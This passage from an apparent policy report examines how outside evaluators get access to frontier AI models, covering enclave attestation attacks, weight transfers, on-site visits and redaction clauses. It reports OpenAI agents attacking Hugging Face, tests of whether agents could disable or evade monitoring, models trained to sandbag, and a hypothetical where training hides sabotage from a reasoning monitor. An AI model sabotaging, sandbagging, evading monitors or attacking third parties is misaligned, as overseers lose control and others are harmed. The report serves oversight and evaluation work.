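With the key, the attacker can sign a false report that an ordinary computer is a genuine enclave. The developer would check the report, find nothing wrong and send the weights. TEE.fail worked against Intel's TDX, which protected the host memory in the Gemini pilot. TEE.fail also showed that forged reports could undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips. Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to stop.

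Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break an enclave's guarantees. The 2025 attacks suggest that a company with physical access to the machine could break them alone. Enclaves are still useful, because a remote hacker can't install an interposer and a developer's ordinary engineers can't casually read the evaluator's questions. But each party should choose the host as if the host could read everything in the enclave.

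Weights usually need the most protection because a developer can't get them back once they leak. The machine running the evaluation should therefore normally be in the developer's data centre or with a cloud company that already stores the model. This protects the evaluator's questions from accidental reuse in training, the most common worry about benchmarks, but not from a determined developer who opens its own server and attaches equipment to it. That risk is probably acceptable for a hate-speech benchmark.

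A government test that contains secret details about weapons needs another host. The two sides could use a data centre that neither controls, where both inspect and seal the server. *TRUCE* (2024) describes an option that needs less technology, in which a third party receives the model and the questions and runs the test without encryption inside the machine. Each side then has to trust the third party's staff completely.

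A small evaluator's office is a poor place to put the enclave for a leading model. An intruder, or an employee alone there for a weekend, would have the physical access the attacks need. A nonprofit that can keep out opportunistic hackers, roughly RAND's second security level, can't be expected to guard a server against professionals.

Guarding the building isn't enough if the attestation report comes from a machine somewhere else. A thief could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and then answer attestation requests in place of the real machine. The parties should accept reports only from particular chips that somebody has checked are in the agreed building.

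Developers already have to protect model weights on their own servers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach a small program called a loader. A separate server releases the decryption key only after verifying what software the loader is running. At the time, the technology for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips was immature, so Anthropic said it would rely on its computing suppliers for the physical security of their data centres.

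### Handing over a copy of the weights

Giving an evaluator its own copy of the weights is the best arrangement for the quality of a technical evaluation. The evaluator can run any test at any hour, change its plans without asking, and keep its methods secret. It can also repeat a test a year later, after the developer has replaced the model.

The developer gives up nearly all control in return. It can't recall a leaked copy, as Meta and Mistral found, and it can't detect misuse of the model or close a misuser's account. Tampering is the only threat this arrangement contains well, because the evaluator's copy is separate from the release version.

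Running the model on 25 chips would also cost $54,000 for a 30-day month, assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour (25 × $3 × 720 hours). Fine-tuning would take several times as many chips. Guarding the machines properly could cost more than running them.

Trask and colleagues write that evaluators receive weights for some high-stakes tests, but most struggle to get them. Those who succeed tend to have close ties to the developer, for example as employees. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights so that it could keep its benchmark secret. Transferring a closed model's weights is hard to justify when a research API can do so much, unless the recipient is a government laboratory with very strong security. A transfer makes more sense shortly before the developer publishes the weights anyway, because an early leak would then do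 much less damage.

### Bringing evaluators into the building

Evaluators have to read records and talk to people to learn why a team ignored a warning or whether staff follow the company's safety rules, because the model's weights don't contain this information. Tlaie and Farrell generally prefer on-site evaluation because it lets the developer control access to the weights and training data. But in March 2025 they thought it wasn't yet feasible, since governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. These are still serious obstacles to inspections between countries, but private evaluators have since worked inside several American companies.

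Other industries routinely supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues mention document reading rooms, escorts, background checks and temporary accounts that expire automatically. They also suggest having one liaison coordinate the visit so that engineers don't have to answer the same request twice.

In the first half of 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, according to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026). The researcher acted as a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. OpenAI then tried a more closely supervised version of this test.

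### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher working at OpenAI in a pilot meant to show what deep access for outsiders could look like. The researchers studied OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. CNA reported that they wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system covered and find out whether agents could disable it or get around it.

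UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, relaying CNBC, reported that two researchers evaluating the system could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff while OpenAI employees escorted them. The researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and they found several weaknesses in the system.

Keeping the devices in the building stopped the researchers from taking files away by mistake, but they could still remember what they had read. Escorts could notice someone photographing a screen or entering the wrong room, but engineers may speak less frankly about problems when a colleague is listening. Neither group has published evidence on whether this happened.

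The period contained 16 weekdays, so two researchers who came every weekday would have worked 32 days in total. If each had a full-time escort, OpenAI would have spent 32 days of staff time on supervision alone. That is little for a company of OpenAI's size, but supervision would take far more staff time if ten evaluators came for four months, the length of Apollo Research's later engagement.

The pilot's researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they announced their results. A return visit of a few days, arranged at the start, would have let them do so.

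The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood announced the results on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the pilot ended. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Reuters reported that the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they could in some earlier evaluations, and that they expected more openness in future. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, by contrast, METR could tell readers that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

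The arrangement worked well for finding faults but much less well for informing the public. OpenAI received the detailed findings and could act on them, and there is no public sign that either researcher leaked anything. But the trial involved only two people over three weeks, and they had every reason to be careful because it was the first of its kind at the company.

A second investigation that summer shows that a narrow scope can limit what evaluators learn, even when their access is excellent. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days on the premises examining how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's text. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI set the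 terms and limited the work to the week of the attack, which left out the first seven weeks of a two-month episode.

### What safeguards cost the evaluation

Every arrangement makes some tests slower or impossible. The times below are rough estimates for a closed model.

| Arrangement | Money | Time | Quality of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Engineers to build it and reviewers for new code | Minutes for functions on the menu, days for new ones | High for tests of the model; the developer may see the methods |
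| Secure enclave | Slightly more computing, plus lawyers and code reviewers | Weeks of preparation, then little delay | High for secret tests with a fixed plan; poor for trial and error |
| Transfer of weights | Chips and strong security at the evaluator | Months to secure the site, then no waiting | Highest for tests of the model |
| Supervised work on site | Escorts, devices and travel | Days to arrange, then limited by the length of the visit | Highest for records and working practices; hard for others to check |

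Some safeguards remove the information an evaluator needs. Tlaie and Farrell recommend differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether any one record was in the data. For a simple count, a standard version adds an error whose average size is 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy, so ε = 0.1 gives an average error of 10. If an evaluator asks how many training documents mention a certain virus and the answer is 40,000, an error of 10 doesn't matter. But if the evaluator asks whether a particular test question was in the training data, the answer is 0 or 1, and an error of that size hides it.

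Reducing results to a single score causes a similar problem. A model could score 20% on a hacking test because it lacks the skill, because it refused most of the tasks or because the test software crashed. An evaluator who can read even 50 of the transcripts can usually tell which. A developer worried about leaks can let the evaluator read them on the server without downloading them, which protects the text and is only somewhat less convenient.

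Too little access is dangerous mainly because it can give false reassurance. A test that can't detect a fault gives the same clean result whether or not the model has one. Charnock and colleagues point out that limited access can also make evaluators overestimate a danger, for instance when they have no time to repeat a test that gave a surprising result.

### Finding the least access that answers the question

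The developer and the evaluator can avoid much of this by starting with the question and then deciding on the access. Suppose the evaluator has to advise on the release of a new model that may be good at hacking.

1. Write down the question and the decision that depends on it. "Is the model safe?" is too broad to settle. "Can the model break into a typical company network when it isn't holding back?" is specific enough to plan for.
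2. List the evidence that could answer it, starting with the least sensitive. Written answers are the cheapest. OpenAI's replies to a checklist raised the evaluator's confidence in its results for GPT-5, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), although the evaluator still has to trust such replies. After that might come raw reasoning, a helpful-only version, scores from activations and finally fine-tuning.
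3. For each item, ask what result would change the advice. If no result would, leave the item out. Unpublished details of the model's architecture, for example, would rarely affect a judgement about its hacking skills.
4. Choose the place to suit the evidence. Use a research API for tests of the model's internals, on-site work for records and interviews, and an enclave if the questions have to stay secret. Consider a transfer of weights only if none of these can run a test that the decision depends on.
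5. Try the arrangement on a model with a known fault. The developer could train a copy to hold back on hacking tasks without telling the evaluator which copy it is. If the evaluator can't pick it out, a clean result for the real model means very little.
6. Agree in advance what would justify more access. If activation scores suggest that the model recognises tests, for instance, the evaluator may fine-tune a separate copy. Without such an agreement, the two sides will be negotiating in the last few days before release.
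7. Write down what the evaluator could not test, why, and how the gap affects the answer.

The procedure works less well when nobody knows what to look for. An evaluator who asks only narrow questions may never hear about a failed experiment that worried the training team. Finding out what the company has overlooked requires at least fairly broad permission to read records and talk to staff. It doesn't require the weights or write permissions, so the developer can still withhold both.

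The record in step 7 can be short. For the hacking evaluation, it might look like this:

| Not tested | Reason | What the evaluator may have missed | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hacking tasks | The developer refused | Skills that prompts alone don't bring out | The measured skill is a minimum |
| Activations inside each block | The research API returns only values between blocks | Some internal signs of holding back | Slightly less confidence |
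| Two of the six planned networks | The evaluator ran out of time | Skill at attacking older systems | No conclusion about those systems |
| The repaired classifier | Access ended before the repair | A repair that doesn't work | The answer covers only the earlier version |

The reason for a gap matters as much as the gap itself. More time would have filled the gap left by the missing networks, and a return visit would have covered the classifier. When a developer refuses access, it needs to explain why, because readers can't otherwise tell whether it was protecting the model or avoiding the result.

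## Agreeing on confidentiality, conflicts of interest and publication

The contract an evaluator signs before starting work determines whether it has the right to publish a record of what it couldn't test. It also sets what the evaluator must keep secret and may limit which other developers it works for. Evaluators and developers argued over these terms in the autumn of 2026, and the agreements OpenAI announced in November differ a good deal from one another.

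### What a confidentiality agreement can do

A confidentiality agreement lists the information an outside party has to protect, who may see it, what they may use it for and how long the duty lasts. Most agreements make exceptions for information that is already public or that the outside party works out independently. If an analyst breaks the agreement, the developer can sue for damages or ask a court to order the analyst to stop. The threat of legal action deters people with a career to lose, but not a hacker with a stolen password, who hasn't signed the agreement.

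The agreement also helps to preserve the information's legal protection as a trade secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, but only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive sets a similar test. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty of confidence loses the property right in it. A developer therefore needs a signed agreement even with an evaluator it trusts. Some American courts have held that protection can lapse when the duty expires, so a three-year agreement may be too short for a training method that stays valuable for five years.

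A contract can also forbid things that trade-secret law allows. The US act doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, so an evaluator who calculated a model's width from its logits might have a defence. The developer can add a clause that bans the calculation or permits it only for an agreed test.

A confidentiality agreement cannot restore secrecy after a leak. If someone posts a training recipe online and it becomes generally known, rivals who had no part in the leak can use it. The developer can still sue whoever posted it, but a small nonprofit evaluator could pay only a fraction of the loss. If the recipe was worth $200 million and the evaluator has $10 million, the developer recovers at most 5%, unless insurance covers more.

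A contract also cannot make people forget what they have learned. Some agreements between technology companies have a "residuals" clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember without notes. Such a clause would let evaluators use the tacit knowledge that AI developers want to protect. A more useful clause would bar the evaluator for a year from advising another developer on training.

The law also limits what an agreement can stop people from disclosing. The US act protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to a government official or a lawyer, but not people who tell a journalist or report a danger that involves no violation. The EU directive has a broader exception, which covers revealing misconduct or wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. Many dangerous findings about a model would involve no illegal act, so an evaluator in the US should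 ask for a clause that lets it warn a named government body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The dispute over who controls the reports

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Two people familiar with the talks said that the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

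Both companies disputed at least part of this. Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. But according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research had no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently after their pilot that summer, so that practice can't have been universal.

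A developer with a right to comment can point out mistakes, but the evaluator decides what to change. A right to redact lets the developer remove certain kinds of information, and a right to approve lets it block the whole report. Anthropic's distinction between old and new partners is understandable, but it gives Anthropic the most control over the firms with the least power to object.

A developer's right to redact can also become a right to approve publication if the contract defines "confidential" too broadly. Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learns during the work, the evaluator needs consent to publish any finding. The definition should therefore exclude the evaluator's own conclusions. It should also exclude the evaluator's test scores, unless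 the developer can say what secret a score would reveal.

One of Reuters' sources said the parties were also discussing two ways to stop embedded evaluators from carrying secrets to rivals. Developers' employees would observe the embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one developer couldn't work at another at the same time.

The developer's observers would discourage deliberate theft, but they would also see which records the evaluators asked for and could warn colleagues what the report was likely to criticise. Using an observer from the security team who has no duty to report on the investigation's progress would keep most of the protection and make such warnings less likely.

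The effect of the ban depends on whom it covers. METR had six employees inside Anthropic from October and agreed to assess an OpenAI training run in November. A ban on whole organisations would have forced METR to choose between the two developers, but under a ban on individuals it could have sent different people and kept the teams apart. Covering only individuals is better, because few organisations can do this work and tying each to one developer would also prevent comparisons between developers.

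A ban on simultaneous work also gives little protection by itself, since an evaluator could finish at one developer on Friday and start at its rival on Monday. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments address this with "cool off periods" between engagements. These gaps reduce the number of engagements an evaluator can do. Someone who does four-month engagements one after another can complete three a year. With a six-month gap after each, they complete one every ten months, or 1.2 a year, which is 60% fewer. A shorter gap makes sense for someone who saw only test results, most of which lose their value when the model goes on sale.

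### Money, jobs and free computing

The most obvious conflict of interest for evaluators is financial. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. A harsh report could therefore put Accenture's other income at risk, even if the people who write it are scrupulous. In September, evaluators published an open letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that set out minimum conditions for their work. Tom's Guide describes a letter, apparently the same one, that opposes embedded evaluators having other significant business with the developer they assess.

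Goodfire, which will study the internals of OpenAI's models during training, has a different potential conflict. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may hope for another offer, though its refusal might also suggest that it values its independence. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, so thezvi compares it to contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may well find important faults, but readers shouldn't treat its work as an audit.

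Unpaid evaluators have conflicts too. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its assessment, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and desks. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but it needed access to the model. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

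METR was unusually open in its account of the *Frontier Risk Report*, writing that its need for good relations with the companies affected both the project's design and smaller judgements along the way. It pushed back on relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It still stood by its conclusions. Many editors would have cut such claims anyway, so the omissions don't show that METR softened an important finding. But because of them, readers shouldn't take the absence of criticism as praise.

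Past collaboration can create as serious a conflict of interest as money. Apollo Research has published joint research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, and it is now assessing whether OpenAI's models undermine their developers' control. Its researchers know the systems well because of that earlier work, but they may be assessing some methods they helped to develop or test.

The developer has a conflict of interest as well, because it chooses its assessors. Transluce reports that OpenAI must approve each member of its embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible, but a developer could also use it to keep out a known critic. If the developer had to explain each refusal in writing, an evaluator could report a pattern of doubtful ones.

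A useful disclosure would cover payments over the past few years, free computing, shares, job offers, joint papers and work for rival developers. It should appear in the report itself, so readers see it with the findings.

### What the agreements of 2026 allow

The table compares two earlier METR projects with the four agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November. A dash marks a term that press coverage leaves unclear.

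| Work | Scope | Length | What the developer may redact | May the evaluator disclose redactions? | Use of staff conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Risks from AI agents used inside four developers | One month | Any non-public information about itself | Yes; METR noted those it thought highly relevant | – |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | One week of agent activity at OpenAI | Six days on site | Non-public information | They could say whether their conclusions had lost anything important | – |
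| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about models subverting control | Four months | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, and explain the effect on its conclusions | Only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | – | Confidential information | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | With researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
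| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | – | Confidential information | – | – |

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had the most freedom over the final text. The companies could decide which of their non-public facts METR used, but had no right to approve the report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit some reports for approval.

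METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before the company had approved any non-public information for the public report. METR wrote a private report for each company before asking for this approval, so a company could apparently have read unwelcome findings about itself and then withdrawn. The public knows that four companies took part to the end but can't tell from the terms whether any others dropped out. METR could have kept the offer attractive and still informed readers by publishing how many companies started, without naming them.

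The Hugging Face investigation gave the evaluators less control. According to Reuters, OpenAI redacted non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators after a serious incident influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. The evaluators could not have read a complete set of transcripts in six days. They said that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents" (quoted in Mother Jones) and that these agents had much worse judgement than people.

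The November agreement with Apollo has the most detailed terms. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, describes a similar rule for access, under which OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it would look bad.

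That promise is valuable but hard to enforce. A finding about how a model was trained nearly always contains some detail of the training, so a developer that dislikes the finding will usually have a legitimate reason to cut the evidence. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions is the stronger protection, because it doesn't depend on proving the developer's motive.

Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. This lets people other than OpenAI's managers see what the managers removed, although the committee is still part of the wider organisation being assessed.

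Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. This restriction could matter more than any redaction. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in the internal model but not in the released ones, the public report would contain only the reassuring results about the released models.

METR will set its own priorities within the training run it studies, but OpenAI acknowledged that the study is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope. thezvi points out that none of the four projects is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

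The disagreement over scope continued after the work was announced. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". If he is right, Apollo may be unable to reach a conclusion on some of its four claims, though it can say so publicly.

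### Turning a conversation into evidence

Suppose an OpenAI engineer informally tells an Apollo researcher that a team switched off a monitor for two weeks. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, a statement the company vouches for. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

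The rule has some merit, because people misremember things and an engineer may know only some of the facts. But OpenAI can infer from a request for attestation that somebody mentioned the monitor. If only three people knew about it, the company can guess who. Apollo can reduce this risk by asking for the records of every monitor over several months, so that the request doesn't point to one conversation.

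OpenAI also approves in advance a list of employees Apollo can talk to, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries NPR's reporting. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The rule still makes it hard for a worried employee to raise a problem quietly, and that employee may be the only person who knows where the assessors should look.

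### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI's staff also have to know what they may tell an evaluator. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside evaluators.

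In a statement on 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in a public letter. The company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, and said it doesn't dismiss anyone for this and forgives mistakes made in good faith. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited unnamed sources in reporting that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

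The researchers reject this explanation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

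The letter warned that the dismissals were discouraging open discussion among their former colleagues. Wang wrote that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups could be dismissed next. OpenAI replied that it encourages such debate, agrees with the letter's recommendations and remains committed to outside assessors. It says it generally keeps employment matters private and hasn't specified publicly what the three did, so outsiders can't check either account.

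A clearer procedure would help in both situations the two sides describe. Before an investigation begins, the developer can give its contact person a written list of the records the evaluators may see and name a colleague who will decide doubtful cases within a day. The contact person then logs each item they share. Comparing the log with the list shows whether an employee shared something forbidden, and gives an employee who kept to the list proof that they did. Informal remarks won't appear in the log, so the developer also needs to tell staff which subjects they can discuss without asking.

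### Protecting a secret or hiding a bad result

Developers have a strong argument for redaction, because the training detail that explains a model's bad behaviour may also be a trade secret. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. A delay is reasonable when the finding is a working method of getting past a monitor, since publishing it at once would help anyone who wanted to use it.

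Critics reply that the same powers can hide unwelcome results. The open letter asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Korbak called Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing. Mother Jones argued that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what it covers. Some of these critics have interests of their own. Korbak had just lost his job at OpenAI, and the publisher of Mother Jones has sued the company.

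OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a reasonable argument for starting small, but a less convincing one for withholding rights that would hardly burden the company, such as letting every evaluator say that a redaction exists.

The developers have the better case on what a report can leave out, since they can have good reasons to remove a training method. But the critics are more persuasive that readers should be told when something important has been removed, because it is much harder to think of a good reason to hide this. The main exception is when the position of the gap would reveal the secret.

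### One finding redacted in three ways

Suppose a developer relies on a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage. An evaluator gives the model 200 tasks that it is known to sabotage, and checks how often its reasoning mentions the sabotage. It does this with a checkpoint from before the last stage of training and again with one from after it. The full report would read:

The model's reasoning mentioned the sabotage in 180 of 200 runs before the last stage of training, and in 40 of 200 afterwards. During that stage, the developer rewarded the model whenever a filter found nothing suspicious in its reasoning, so the monitor can't be relied on to catch sabotage.

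The figures are invented. The third sentence contains the secret, because the developer doesn't want rivals to know how it used the filter.

**General wording.** The developer replaces the third sentence with "During that stage, the developer used a confidential method that affected the reasoning text." Readers can still see that the rate fell from 90% to 20%. They can also check that chance doesn't explain the fall. The standard error of the difference is

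√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035,

so the drop of 0.7 is about 20 standard errors. Another evaluator with access to the raw reasoning could repeat the test. Readers know roughly what caused the problem, but not whether other developers use the same method.

In a report with **a marked gap**, the developer removes the first three sentences, and the evaluator keeps the conclusion and adds that the developer has withheld evidence essential to it. Readers have to trust the evaluator. They can't tell whether the monitor misses 80% of sabotage or 15%, and another evaluator wouldn't know which checkpoints to compare. But readers do know that a serious claim exists, and a regulator or board member knows what to ask for.

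In a **silent removal**, the developer cuts the whole passage and the contract forbids mentioning the removal. Readers learn only that the developer uses a monitor to read the model's reasoning. They would probably find this reassuring, although the evaluator concluded the opposite.

| | General wording | Marked gap | Silent removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the problem | Yes | No | No |
| Whether chance could explain it | Yes | No | No |
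| Cause | In outline | No | No |
| Whether another evaluator could repeat the test | Yes, with access | Only by designing a new one | No |
| Whether the report left out something important | Yes | Yes | No |

General wording can still reveal something about the developer's method. An expert at a rival might guess it from the words "affected the reasoning text", especially if only a few methods would produce such a large drop. The developer could ask for vaguer wording, such as "a change in training", and the reader would lose only the rough description of the cause.

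A statement like METR's, that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions, helps expose silent removal. An honest evaluator couldn't sign it in this example. Readers used to seeing the statement would notice its absence, as long as the contract doesn't require the evaluator to sign it in advance.

### Writing the redaction clause

The parties can settle most of these disputes before anyone knows what the findings are. A workable clause would include:

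- a closed list of what the developer may redact, such as unpublished training methods, security details and unfixed weaknesses
- a written reason for each redaction, which the evaluator can show to an agreed referee
- the evaluator's right to mark every gap and explain what it does to the conclusions
- a deadline, after which the evaluator may publish if the developer hasn't replied
- a date on which each redaction ends unless the developer renews it with a reason

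Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a fault before they publish it, and the same period would be a sensible starting point for weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. The deadline for comments on the rest of the report can be much shorter, since a report on whether to release a model is of little use if it appears two months after the release. METR, for example, gave four companies one week to comment.

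The referee needs to understand the subject, hold no shares in the developer and sign the same confidentiality agreement. A retired judge with a technical adviser could fill this role. A government institute might be better for security matters, though some developers would hesitate to share their training methods with it.

The end date matters because many algorithmic secrets lose their value within months or a few years. The evaluator can publish a hash of the full report along with the redacted version. When the developer releases the full text, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that nobody has rewritten it. The evaluator should add a long random number to the file before hashing it and keep the number secret until the full text is released. Otherwise a rival could try thousands of guesses for a redacted sentence and use the hash to find the right one.
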